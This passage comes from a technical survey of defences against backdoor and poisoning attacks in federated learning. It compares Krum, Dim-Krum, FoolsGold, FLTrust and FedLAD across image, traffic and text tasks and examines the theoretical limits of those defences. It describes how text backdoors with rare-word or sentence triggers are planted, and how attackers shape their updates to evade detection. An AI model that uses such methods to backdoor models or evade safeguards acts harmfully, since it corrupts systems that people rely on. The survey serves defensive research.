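| The right 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.008 | Practically 0 |
| A random 1,000 | About 1 | About 4,000 | 49% |

So the defence needs the right weights, but the server lacks the information to identify them. Using a thousand weights chosen at random is far worse than using all the weights.

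The result also depends on generous assumptions. Zhang and colleagues say they use the bell curve only for illustration. Their proof adds up the variances of the weights, which is valid only if the weights are uncorrelated. In a neural network, they often move together. In the extreme case where the thousand backdoored weights always rise and fall in step, they contain no more information than a single weight, and the error is 36% instead of practically zero.

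I would worry most about the attacker's own randomness.

The theorem assumes that a malicious update varies as much as an honest one, but an attacker can remove that variation. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, test one such attack, called "a little is enough". The malicious clients estimate the average and spread of the honest updates, then send the average shifted by a small multiple of the spread. If the multiple is 0.5, *r* is 0.5 for every weight, and with a million weights the theorem's bound is 0.00008. But the malicious update's squared distance from the average is a quarter of a typical honest update's, so it looks more normal than nearly all the honest updates.

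Zhang and colleagues also estimated *r* in real models. It was higher for attacks on MNIST than for a trigger-word attack on four text datasets. With all weights included, the malicious text update was closer to its neighbours than the median client's update was. Restricting the comparison to the weights with the largest shifts raised *r* for text and made little difference for images. These results fit the dilution argument, but they don't show that text itself causes the difference, because the image and text tests also used different networks and attacks.

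### How Dim-Krum chooses weights

Dim-Krum is a version of Multi-Krum that tries to find the right weights by looking for large differences. For each pair of clients, the server calculates the absolute difference between their updates in every weight, keeps the largest ones and averages them:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l\in T_{ij}} |\Delta_{i,l}-\Delta_{j,l}|$$

*T*ᵢⱼ is the set of *K* weights in which clients *i* and *j* differ most, so each pair can have a different set. By default, *K* is a thousandth of the number of weights in the model. The text classifier in the paper has roughly 8.4 million weights, so each comparison uses about 8,400.

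The server then uses these distances to score the clients, much as Krum does, and averages the lowest-scoring client's update with those of its nearest neighbours. With ten clients, it keeps six updates.

The server adds 0.9 times a client's previous score to its new one, so evidence builds up over the rounds. If the random variation is independent from round to round, a persistent difference eventually stands out about 4.4 times as clearly as in a single round. The server also adds random noise to the combined update in every round but the last, to weaken any backdoor that gets through. The default noise is five times the spread of the accepted updates.

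Dim-Krum, which compares only the largest differences, should help much more against strong backdoors in a few weights than against weak ones spread over many. In the example with a million weights, the thousand largest differences between a malicious and an honest update would include only about five of the backdoored weights, and the other 995 would be there by chance. If the backdoor instead shifted just 20 weights, by ten standard deviations each, comparing all million weights would give an error of about 16%, while the thousand largest differences would include practically all 20.

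Large differences can also come from honest clients' data. If one client has only sports news and another has only business news, Dim-Krum compares them on the weights where their topics matter most, and its memory reinforces the difference in every round. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeed much less often against Dim-Krum than against ordinary Krum, but this advantage is smaller when the clients' data is non-IID.

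### The error that no rule can remove

A better choice of weights can't solve every problem with non-IID data, because the updates sometimes don't contain enough information to identify the attackers. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022) gives a short proof. Suppose a model has one weight, and eight clients send −1 while two send 1. The server knows that two of the ten clients are malicious, but not which two.

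The two clients that sent 1 may be malicious, in which case the honest average is −1. Or they may be honest clients with unusual data, and two of the others may be malicious, in which case the honest average is −0.5. The server receives the same ten numbers either way. Its best compromise is −0.75, which is off by 0.25 in both cases, because any other answer is further off in one of them.

With *n* clients, *f* of them malicious, and honest updates of length at most *R*, the same argument shows that no rule can guarantee an error below

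$$\frac{f}{n-f}\,R$$

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a related result for the whole of training. They measure how much honest clients differ by ζ², the average squared distance between one honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient. For any training algorithm, there are cases in which the final model still has a squared gradient of at least the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2$$

The gradient would be zero at the best model for the honest clients, so this minimum measures how far training falls short of that model. More rounds or computing power won't reduce it. Doubling the malicious share doubles the minimum, and doubling the typical difference between clients quadruples it.

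The squared version of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' bound grows with the square of the malicious share, while this one grows with the share itself because ζ² limits only the average difference. A small group of honest clients can be extremely unusual without raising the average much, and attackers can imitate that group.

Karimireddy and colleagues also found a method, bucketing, that comes within a constant factor of the minimum. It puts the clients into random groups of *s*, averages the updates in each group and applies a rule such as Krum to the averages. The averages vary less than the individual updates, but one malicious client can corrupt its whole group's average. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, they can control up to ten of the 50 averages with groups of two, and up to ten of the 20 with groups of five. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that bucketing isn't guaranteed to reduce the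 differences in every round, and that an attacker can do the most damage in the rounds where it doesn't.

An attacker can even exploit these differences without sending anything unusual. In Karimireddy and colleagues' "mimic" attack, all malicious clients copy one honest client, which gives that client's data too much influence. No server can tell the copies from the original by looking at the updates. FoolsGold would stop the copies from gaining influence, but it would also give the honest client a weight of zero, so an attacker could exclude whichever client it chose to copy.

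### When the malicious share is too high

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that client differences also reduce the number of attackers that any rule can tolerate. They point out that a fixed limit such as ζ² doesn't hold even for some simple problems. In one of their examples, a model has a single weight θ. One client's gradient is θ and the other's is always 0, so the difference between them grows without limit as θ grows. They therefore allow the differences to increase with the length of the average honest gradient:

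$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert g_i-\bar g\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert \bar g\rVert^2$$

*H* is the set of honest clients, *g*ᵢ is client *i*'s gradient and *ḡ* is their average. *G* describes the differences that remain even at the best model, and *B* describes how quickly they grow away from it. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

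If *B* is 0, this is the familiar requirement that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. If *B*² is 2, the limit falls to a quarter.

The proof again uses two situations that look the same to the server. For most clients, the loss hardly changes with the choice of model. A small group strongly prefers one model, and an equally small group strongly prefers another. One of these groups is malicious, but the server can't tell which, and the other clients don't help it decide. A rare disease could produce a similar situation if only a few hospitals had scans of it.

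Below the limit, there is still a minimum error in the honest clients' loss:

$$\text{error} \ge \frac{G^2}{8c}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}$$

Here *c* is a constant that describes how sharply the loss curves. The second fraction shows how the malicious share and *B* combine:

| Malicious share | *B*² = 0 | *B*² = 2 | *B*² = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
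| 20% | 0.33 | 1.00 | No guarantee |
| 30% | 0.75 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

When 5% of clients are malicious, a large increase in *B* makes little difference to the minimum error, but at 10% the same increase multiplies it by eight. A defence tested with few attackers might therefore seem to work on a new task and then fail when slightly more attackers join. In Allouah and colleagues' test on MNIST, where each client held only one digit, several rules failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

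These worst-case bounds apply to servers that have only the clients' updates and must handle any attacker. FLTrust also has a root dataset, which could show which of two groups is honest, and FoolsGold assumes a particular kind of attacker. Both can do better than the bounds when their conditions hold, but they may not hold on a new task. The bounds also concern the model's overall error, which a successful backdoor may barely change, so a small minimum error does not mean the model is safe from backdoors.

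### Whether larger models are harder to defend

None of the bounds so far contains the number of weights, *d*. El-Mhamdi and colleagues introduce it by assuming that the maximum length of an update, *R*, grows in proportion to √*d*. For a model with a trillion weights and one malicious client in a thousand, they calculate that the squared error can't be guaranteed to fall below about a million.

That error is small compared with an honest update. Under the same assumption, the update's squared length can be a trillion, so the error is about a thousandth of its length. The fraction would be the same in a model with ten weights. Model size does more harm if the honest updates mostly cancel out, because even a thousandth of one client's update may then be large compared with their average.

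A more convincing reason to expect trouble is that each client has little data compared with the number of weights. Even if all clients draw their examples from the same source, El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a gradient calculated from *m* examples typically differs from the true one by

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

where σ is the spread of a single example's gradient in each weight. Using LoRA, which reduced the number of trained weights by a factor of 400 in the LLaMA experiments described earlier, would make this distance 20 times smaller if σ stayed the same. There is no guarantee that it would, since LoRA trains different weights. The distance of the backdoor from the honest average might also shrink.

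Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves a result in which the number of weights matters directly. It concerns linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest kinds of model, trained on *H* honest and *P* poisoned examples. The training algorithm combines the examples' gradients using either the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all of them) or an average that first shortens any very long gradients. With high probability, attackers can make any model they like a stopping point for training if

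$$d \ge 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

This requires about 1.7 million weights if 1 example is poisoned for every 100 honest ones, but only 16,900 if 1 is poisoned for every 10.

The intuition is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. An honest example's gradient points only slightly towards the right model, by about 1/√*d* of its length, where *d* is the number of weights, and has little in common with other honest gradients. Attackers can align their gradients exactly, so with 10,000 weights, one poisoned example could offset about 100 honest ones.

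Hoang suggests that other reasonable rules may face the same problem, but the proof covers only these two. The proof also assumes that honest inputs are equally likely to point in every direction, which isn't true of real images and sentences, and it requires about a billion honest examples for 16,900 weights, so it's hard to derive a precise limit for a neural network from it.

The attackers in Hoang's theorem choose their inputs as well as their labels. Hoang argues that label flipping, which leaves the inputs unchanged, is weaker by a factor of √*d* in high dimensions. A defence that stops label flipping on a small image classifier may therefore have faced a much weaker attack than it would on a text generator, where attackers can write whole training examples.

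### What a new task changes

The quantities in these results correspond to different parts of a task, so two text tasks may have less in common than a text task and an image task.

| Quantity | What changes it |
|---|---|
| Relative backdoor strength, *r* | Data type, output and architecture, through both the backdoor's shift and the honest spread |
| Differences between honest clients, ζ, *G* and *B* | Division of the data; also the output, if clients disagree about the right answer |
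| Number of weights, *d* | Architecture and the choice of which weights to train |
| Examples per client, *m* | Division of the data |
| Malicious share, *f*/*n* | The number of clients and attackers, not the task itself |

The share of malicious clients often changes with the task. One compromised hospital out of ten is 10%, while one compromised phone out of 10,000 is 0.01%.

Karimireddy and colleagues show that their minimum error disappears if there aren't too many attackers and a single model can fit every honest client's data, which requires those clients to agree about the right answer. When one model can fit all this data, *G* is 0 in the notation above. They expect this to be possible for most large neural networks, which have enough weights to fit almost anything.

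Extra weights don't help if two clients want different outputs for the same input. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a phone keyboard completing "my name is". Each user wants a different name, and no model can satisfy them all unless it knows who is typing. In contrast, they say, people mostly agree on the labels when classifying images or recognising the emotion in a text. By this argument, moving a defence from images to sentiment classification should be less risky than moving it from sentiment classification to text generation, even though only the first move changes the type of data.

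### What cosine similarity leaves out

Even with a perfect reference, a single cosine similarity gives little information about an update with many weights. Suppose the reference is (1, 0, 0). The updates (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) both have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it, so FLTrust would give them the same trust score, but they move the second weight in opposite directions. Wang, Hu and Zou (2023) show in *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* that honest and poisoned models can receive the same similarity score despite having very different weights. In a larger model, updates with the same score can differ in more weights.

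Cosine similarity can also become less informative as training goes on. Each honest update has a part shared by all honest clients, which improves the model for everyone, and a part from the client's own data and random sampling. As the model approaches its best state, the shared part shrinks towards zero. If the individual part doesn't shrink as fast, the updates' directions become mostly noise.

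Suppose there are 100 honest clients whose individual parts are unrelated. When the shared and individual parts are equally long, each update has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the average. When the shared part has vanished, the similarity is about 0.1, and it is that high only because the average includes each client's own update. A threshold of 0.5 would accept nearly every honest client at the start and reject nearly every one at the end.

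*Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of protection near the end of training "late-stage failure" and attributes it to shrinking updates. Shrinking can't fully explain the failure, because if all updates shrink by the same factor, their cosine similarities and the order of their Krum scores don't change. The directions become noise only if the part the updates share shrinks faster than the rest. The paper assumes this elsewhere, when it treats late honest updates as random with an average of zero. It also assumes that attackers keep their updates about as small as honest ones.

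In their example, 20% of clients are malicious and try to make a model defended by Multi-Krum classify cats as dogs. The defence worked for about 20 rounds, but over the next 30 the attack succeeded 42% of the time on average. This fits their account, but one run of one defence doesn't establish the cause. The success rate also doesn't show how many malicious updates got past the defence, although the paper interprets it that way.

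Karimireddy and colleagues expect the opposite, that attackers will stand out more towards the end of training. Their prediction differs because they assume that one model can fit every client's data, so the differences between honest clients' gradients shrink along with the part they share. With *B*² = 1, honest gradients would then keep an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to each other, however small they became. Karimireddy and colleagues also focus on attackers who want to derail training, which takes noticeable changes, while a backdoor may need only small ones.

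The task determines which account applies. Late-stage failure is more likely when clients want different outputs or train on small, noisy batches. This failure may also come early when clients fine-tune a pretrained model that already performs well, because they have less left to learn in common.

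## Experiments on image, network-traffic and text classifiers

In an early test of whether one defence works across tasks, Fung and colleagues ran FoolsGold on images, network traffic and text without changing its settings. It stopped groups of sybils on all three types of data. In the main tests, however, each honest client had a class to itself, which makes honest updates differ from one another whatever kind of data the clients hold.

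### FoolsGold on four datasets

| Dataset | Data | Examples | Features | Classes | Honest clients | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 784 | 10 | 10 | One layer |
| VGGFace2 | Photographs of faces | 7,380 | 150,528 | 10 | 10 | SqueezeNet, VGGNet11 |
| KDDCup99 | Network traffic | 494,020 | 41 | 23 | 23 | One layer |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 1,500 | 10,000 | 50 | 50 | One layer |

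Each honest client holds all the examples of one class, so there are as many honest clients as classes. SqueezeNet and VGGNet11 are deep networks that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. KDDCup99 contains network traffic labelled as normal or as one of various kinds of attack. Its classes are very unbalanced, with as few as five examples in some and more than 280,000 in others.

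The text test used a small dataset, with an average of 30 reviews per class, and a simple model. The researchers turned each review into a one-hot vector, a list of 10,000 numbers recording which features the review has. They trained a single layer with one weight for every combination of feature and class, or 500,000 weights. A model like this adds up the evidence from separate features, so it can't learn that "good" means something else after "not" unless one of the features already records the pair.

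In the standard attack, five sybils relabelled the examples of one class as another. In other tests, several groups of sybils attacked different classes at once. On KDDCup99, five malicious clients each labelled a different kind of harmful traffic as normal, as an attacker might to evade an intrusion detector. The largest test, on MNIST, had 990 sybils that labelled 1s as 7s and only ten honest clients.

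FoolsGold prevented most of these attacks and kept accuracy high, even with 990 sybils. Larger groups are easier for it to detect because each sybil resembles more of the other clients. Multi-Krum stopped working once sybils made up more than about a third of the clients, even with the correct value of *f*. Fung and colleagues also tested FoolsGold on every combination of a true digit and a false one, and five sybils never succeeded more than 2% of the time. When the sybils mixed correctly labelled examples into their data, the highest average success rate was 0.3% on MNIST and zero on KDDCup99 and Amazon.

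### Why one class per client makes detection easier

A short calculation shows how much the division of data contributed to these results. Let *x* be an example's features, *p* the probabilities that a one-layer classifier gives to the classes, and *y* the label, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The model's error is *e* = *p* − *y*. Training on the example changes each weight in proportion to one entry of *e* times one entry of *x*. If two clients train on one example each, the cosine similarity between their updates is therefore

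$$\cos(\Delta_1,\Delta_2) = \cos(e_1,e_2)\,\cos(x_1,x_2)$$

Only the second factor compares the clients' data directly. At the start of training, when the model gives all *C* classes the same probability, the first factor for two clients with different labels is −1/(*C* − 1), which is −0.11 with ten classes and −0.02 with fifty. The second factor can't be larger than 1, so the honest updates start out nearly perpendicular whether the examples are digits, network connections or reviews. The same holds for a client that trains on several examples of one class, with *x* as their average. Similarities can rise later as the model's predictions change.

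Sybils all use the same false label, so at the start their first factor is 1 and their similarity depends entirely on how much their examples overlap, which can vary with the type of data. Two images of the digit 1 have many dark pixels in common. Two reviews with 100 features each might share only 30, which gives a similarity of 0.3. FoolsGold would then give both sybils full weight, because its upper cut-off corresponds to a similarity of about 0.38 when honest clients have nothing in common.

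The formula may explain the one clear difference that Fung and colleagues found between types of data. When every client trained on a single example per round, five sybils succeeded 4.76% of the time on Amazon, but almost never on MNIST and KDDCup99. The researchers attribute this to Amazon's high number of features, which makes similarities vary more. Sparse features would have the same effect, since two sybils with one review each may share very few of them. The difference is small, however. A rate of 4.76% is one in 21, so with so few reviews per class, a single review may account for it.

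Some honest clients resemble the sybils. If the sybils label 1s as 7s, the honest client with the real 7s uses the same label, and the images of the two digits also overlap. FoolsGold's pardoning step is meant to protect such clients. When Fung and colleagues switched it off in the KDDCup99 test with five kinds of harmful traffic, the attacks still failed, but the model made more mistakes on the target class because FoolsGold had penalised an honest client. Pardoning can't help when there is only one attacker, because the attacker's closest match may be an honest client. In the KDDCup99 test with a single attacker, FoolsGold penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the attacker.

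The face-recognition tests add less variety than the size of the networks suggests, because FoolsGold compared only the final layer of each. Roughly the same formula applies to that layer, with *x* as its inputs. In the standard design of VGGNet11, a final layer for ten classes has about 41,000 of the network's 128 million weights, or 0.03%. The tests show that FoolsGold can work with a deep network when it compares only the final layer, but not that it could have used the whole update.

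Fung and colleagues also varied how they divided MNIST and VGGFace2 among the clients, from one class each to a random sample of all classes. The five sybils succeeded less than 1% of the time in every case. The result with random samples is stronger evidence than the main tests, because a random division doesn't itself make honest clients' updates differ. Their updates still differed because each client trained on small random batches. If clients trained for longer between rounds, more of that randomness would average out and their updates would become more alike, and FoolsGold starts to reject honest clients when that happens. The researchers didn't repeat this test on network traffic or text.

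The FoolsGold tests on MNIST, KDDCup99 and Amazon differed in little besides the type of data. In each test, the model had one layer, each class belonged to one client, and FoolsGold used the same settings. Its success is evidence that it works across tasks, but only for one-layer classifiers and when the data is divided among clients in a way that favours FoolsGold.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested FLAME on network traffic from internet-of-things devices. They looked for the smallest amount of random noise that would remove every backdoor from the combined model. Clustering by cosine similarity reduced the amount needed, as did clipping, so the cosine comparison was useful on this kind of traffic.

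### Dim-Krum on four text datasets

Zhang and colleagues used more realistic text classifiers. Their main model was a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words. It first turns each of 25,000 words into an embedding, a list of 300 numbers learned during training. The embeddings account for 7.5 million of the model's roughly 8.4 million weights. Three of the datasets contain reviews to classify as positive or negative. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and the third contains 50,000 Amazon reviews. AgNews contains news stories to sort into four topics.

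There were ten clients with random samples of the same data, and one of them was malicious. Each client took a turn as the attacker, and the researchers averaged the results. Averaged over the four datasets, the attacks succeeded this often:

| Attack | Trigger | Plain averaging | FoolsGold | Krum | Dim-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EP | A rare word, such as "cf"; the attack changes only its embedding | 99.40% | 99.57% | 11.49% | 13.22% |
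| BadWord | A rare word | 99.17% | 99.52% | 64.20% | 15.29% |
| BadSent | The sentence "I watched this 3d movie" | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.45% | 22.16% |
| HiddenKiller | A particular sentence structure | 78.83% | 79.52% | 41.64% | 22.90% |
| Average | | 94.35% | 94.65% | 53.69% | 18.39% |

FoolsGold stopped nearly every attack on one set of Amazon reviews but made no difference on another. Since both sets are reviews, the type of data can't explain this. Fung and colleagues' test had several sybils, and the honest clients had nothing in common. The second test had one attacker, which FoolsGold isn't designed to handle, and the honest clients were as alike as random sampling could make them. The result should concern anyone who expects a lone attacker, but it is little evidence of how FoolsGold performs on text.

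On the same four datasets, Krum stops the EP attack almost completely but hardly stops BadSent at all. EP puts the whole backdoor into the 300 embedding weights of one word. Honest clients rarely encounter that word, so they barely change its embedding, and a large change there is probably easy to notice. BadSent's trigger is a sentence made of common words, so it doesn't produce such a conspicuous change.

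Some of these success rates overstate the backdoor's effect, because a model without a backdoor will sometimes give the attacker's preferred answer by mistake. With Dim-Krum, attacks on the Amazon dataset succeeded 11.44% of the time, while the model got 11.42% of ordinary reviews wrong. On AgNews, attacks succeeded 3.19% of the time. The model got 9.94% of ordinary stories wrong there, or about 3.3% for each of the three wrong topics if the mistakes were spread evenly. Dim-Krum therefore left almost no sign of a backdoor on these two datasets. It did worse on SST-2, where attacks succeeded 32.65% of the time and the ordinary error rate was about 22%. Krum's small advantage over Dim-Krum against EP means very little, because both figures are close to what ordinary mistakes would produce.

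Zhang and colleagues also report that attack success rates against Dim-Krum typically varied by 10 to 20 percentage points depending on which client was malicious. They explain that the rate is low when Dim-Krum identifies the attacker and high when it doesn't. An operator would therefore rarely see the average rate, because the model would usually be nearly clean and occasionally have a working backdoor.

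The researchers don't report true or false positive rates, but Dim-Krum discards four of the ten updates in every round. If one client is malicious, it therefore discards at least three of the nine honest updates, a false positive rate of at least 33%. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points here, and part of that drop came from the noise that Dim-Krum adds. A client with rare data is harder to replace than clients that hold random samples of the same data.

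### What selecting weights contributed

To see what each part of Dim-Krum contributes, Zhang and colleagues changed its selection of weights, its memory and its noise one at a time against BadSent. The share of weights made a dramatic difference:

| Share of weights compared | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 19.82% | 18.72% | 22.16% | 48.07% | 89.10% | 99.91% |

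The smallest share of weights that Dim-Krum compared was about 84 weights, and it worked slightly better than the default of 0.1%. Every version in the table kept the memory and the noise, yet the attack succeeded 99.91% of the time when Dim-Krum compared all the weights. Those two features therefore do almost nothing unless Dim-Krum also selects which weights to compare.

The selection also depends on the memory and the noise, though. The attack succeeded 52.86% of the time without the memory and 64.17% without the noise. If Dim-Krum had excluded the attacker in every round, removing the noise would have made no difference to the backdoor. It must therefore have sometimes included the attacker, and the noise then erased much of what the attacker had added. The drop from 99.91% to 22.16% therefore comes from both better detection and repairing the damage when detection fails. The experiments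 don't include a version with neither memory nor noise, which would have shown how well selection works alone.

The right amount of noise depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues also tested two recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. They reduced the noise from five times to twice the spread of the accepted updates because these networks are more sensitive to changes in their weights. Attacks then succeeded 22.62% and 23.34% of the time on average under Dim-Krum, compared with 61.90% and 67.90% under Krum. Dim-Krum kept its advantage when the architecture changed, but only with retuning, so this doesn't strictly count as task generality.

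The researchers also tested attackers who knew about relative backdoor strength and kept it low. One method penalised the malicious client for moving far from an honest update, and another limited the shift in each weight. According to the theory, this should make detection harder. The attacks' success rates stayed between 13% and 18%, much as before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a shift small enough to escape detection is also small enough for the noise to erase. They ran these tests only on the two rare-word attacks, which Dim-Krum already handled best. An attacker would have more reason to try this approach with a trigger sentence.

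### Are text backdoors harder to detect than image backdoors?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that text backdoors are harder to defend against than image backdoors. Their evidence on images comes partly from *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (Wan and Chen, 2021). They report that Wan and Chen's attacks on image classifiers, with one malicious client in ten, succeeded less than 75% of the time under nearly all the defences. The text attacks often succeeded more than 95% of the time.

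However, the image attacks also stayed below 75% under plain averaging, which makes no attempt to detect attacks, so they were weaker to begin with. They also used different triggers and models, either of which could affect how quickly a backdoor takes hold. A fairer comparison is how much the same defence reduces each attack's success rate. Krum lowered EP's by 88 percentage points and BadSent's by less than three. These two attacks on the same text data therefore differed more under Krum than the image and text attacks that the claim compares.

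Zhang and colleagues' measurements of updates are better evidence, because they don't depend on how quickly the model learns a backdoor. With the BadWord attack on text, the attacker was closer to its neighbours than the median client was, so Krum would have ranked it above a typical client. On MNIST, the attackers were much further from their neighbours.

Even so, the image and text experiments differed in more than the type of data. The image model was LeNet, a small network whose standard version has about 62,000 weights, so the text model was more than 100 times larger. A larger image model would also have more weights unaffected by the attack, which would make detection harder. The attacks differed too. The image figure is an average over three attacks, including label flipping, which changes how the model treats a whole class and so probably changes the weights more than a backdoor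 that must stay inactive on normal inputs.

To estimate relative backdoor strength, Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the spread of honest updates was the same for every weight, because separate estimates were unstable. This assumption is doubtful for word embeddings. Honest clients update the embedding of "the" constantly and that of "cf" hardly ever, so the spread for a rare trigger word may be tiny, which would make the true relative strength much higher than the estimate. The comparison of distances is more reliable because it avoids this assumption.

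The measurements support the narrower claim that Krum has trouble with some backdoors in large text classifiers when it compares every weight. Testing whether text itself is responsible would require image and text models of similar size, and attacks adjusted to succeed equally often under plain averaging.

A defence's results also depend on the kind of attack, so saying that it was tested on language is of little use without naming the attack. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, tested the geometric median on one image task and one language task, and found it more robust than averaging when many of the updates were corrupt. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, text backdoors succeeded 88.10% of the time against the same rule. The geometric median limits how far a few extreme updates can move the model, but a backdoor doesn't need an extreme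 update.

### Selecting weights on images

*FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that selecting which weights to compare can help on images too. Selection may still matter less on images than on text, where Dim-Krum needed it. Zhang and colleagues, a different team, suggest this because their image attacks stood out whichever share of the weights they compared.

FL-OA works much like FLTrust, but the server sends the clients' updates to another organisation, the auditor, which holds the trusted root dataset. For each client, the auditor selects the 30% of weights with the highest importance scores. A weight scores highly if the client changed it a lot, or if the size of its change differs greatly from the median client's. The auditor then calculates the cosine similarity between these weights and an update trained on the root dataset.

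The researchers tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with half of the clients malicious. In the "Gaussian" attack, malicious clients sent random numbers. In their version of an attack called Neurotoxin, malicious clients changed only the 75% of weights that were largest in the global model. Comparing 30% of the weights instead of all of them changed the model's accuracy by the following number of percentage points:

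| Network and attack | IID data | α = 0.6 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Gaussian | +1.36 | +4.22 | +3.75 |
| ResNet18, Neurotoxin | +1.25 | +2.76 | +2.97 |
| ResNet50, Gaussian | +1.47 | +1.98 | +2.43 |
| ResNet50, Neurotoxin | +1.03 | +0.07 | −0.92 |

Selection helped in 11 of the 12 cases, though some of the gains are small enough to be chance. The two networks have more than ten million weights each, so they are much closer in size to the text classifier in the Dim-Krum experiments than to LeNet. These results are only weak support for the idea that the number of weights matters more than whether the data is text, because accuracy under these attacks doesn't show whether FL-OA would detect a backdoor. The two methods also compare very different shares of the weights, and Dim-Krum had already lost most of its effect on text when it compared 10% of them.

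Zhang, Yu and colleagues also ran FLTrust on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With half of the clients sending random numbers, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.51% to 49.92% on IID data, and from 73.97% to 34.40% when α was 0.1. A poor reference may explain part of the second drop, since the root dataset in that case had 382 images and 79% of them belonged to one class.

The first drop is harder to explain. A random update with more than ten million entries is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, with a typical cosine similarity of about ±0.0003. FLTrust should give it almost no influence, unless honest updates were also nearly perpendicular to the reference. The FLTrust results therefore need an independent check before anyone uses them to judge how well the defence handles images.

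The same experiments suggest that uneven data doesn't always make updates more varied. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the squared Euclidean distance between clients' updates and the combined update when there were no attackers. The highest distance during training was lower when the data was more uneven. They explain that a client with only a few classes hardly changes the weights that belong to the other classes, so fewer weights contribute to the distance. But honest updates that are close together can still differ in direction, and Krum did worse on uneven data. With 30% of clients sending random numbers, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.57% for IID data and 42.05% when α was 0.1.

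### FedLAD's claim to work across tasks

In *FedLAD*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe their defence as "not dependent on specific application settings", based on tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and AG_NEWS, the news dataset from the Dim-Krum experiments. All three tests had ten clients and an α of 0.5, and malicious clients swapped two labels. The researchers used ResNet18 for images and a simple three-layer network for news.

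The share of malicious clients ranged from 20% to 80%. On CIFAR-10 and AG_NEWS, attacks on FedLAD became much more successful once that share passed 50%. On CIFAR-100 this happened only above 70%, which the researchers attribute to the number of classes, since swapping two labels out of 100 affects a small part of the task. The number of classes seems to have mattered more here than the type of data, because the news dataset behaved like CIFAR-10 while CIFAR-100 did not. The results also contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that the attack success rate is low from 20% to 80%.

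A bigger problem is that the method, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, shouldn't be able to remove these attackers. FedLAD assumes that sybils' models are redundant, so it lists the clients' models as the rows of a matrix and keeps only those that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. But models that are almost identical can still be independent. For example, neither (1, 0, 0) nor (1, 0.001, 0) is a multiple of the other, although their cosine similarity is practically 1. If each client's training involves some randomness, ten models with millions of weights are almost certain to be independent, and FedLAD would keep all ten and return their plain average.

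Xiong and colleagues report that FedLAD outperformed five other defences, but they don't compare it with plain averaging, so their results can't rule out that FedLAD was in effect averaging. If it was, its similar behaviour on images and news shows only that averaging behaves similarly on both.

CONTRA and Krum were among the five other defences, and both failed on all three datasets when most clients were malicious. The failures seem to carry over from images to text, and Krum's was expected because its proof doesn't cover a malicious majority. The CONTRA results need more caution because Xiong and colleagues describe CONTRA as trusting clients that resemble the majority, which is the reverse of the rule Awan and colleagues published. If Xiong and colleagues' code follows this description, they tested a different defence.

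### Which defences these experiments cover

The table lists the experiments described above. A dash means that none of them covers that combination, though researchers have tested some of these defences on other data.

| Defence | Images | Network traffic | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | Fung and colleagues: MNIST, VGGFace2 | Fung and colleagues: KDDCup99 | Fung and colleagues: 1,500 Amazon reviews; Zhang and colleagues: four datasets, with one attacker |
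| CONTRA | Xiong and colleagues: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | – | Xiong and colleagues: AG_NEWS |
| Krum or Multi-Krum | Fung and colleagues: MNIST; Zhang, Yu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | – | Zhang and colleagues: four datasets; Xiong and colleagues: AG_NEWS |
| Dim-Krum | – | – | Zhang and colleagues: four datasets |
| Geometric median | Pillutla and colleagues: one task | – | Pillutla and colleagues: one task; Zhang and colleagues: four datasets |
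| FLAME | – | Nguyen and colleagues: internet-of-things traffic | – |
| FLTrust | Zhang, Yu and colleagues: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | – | – |
| FL-OA | Zhang, Yu and colleagues: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | – | – |
| FedLAD | Xiong and colleagues: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | – | Xiong and colleagues: AG_NEWS |

Researchers have tested several defences on both images and text, but most of those experiments also changed the network, the attack or the division of data. Only Fung and colleagues' experiments with one-layer classifiers changed the type of data while keeping the other three much the same.

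## Experiments on large pretrained models

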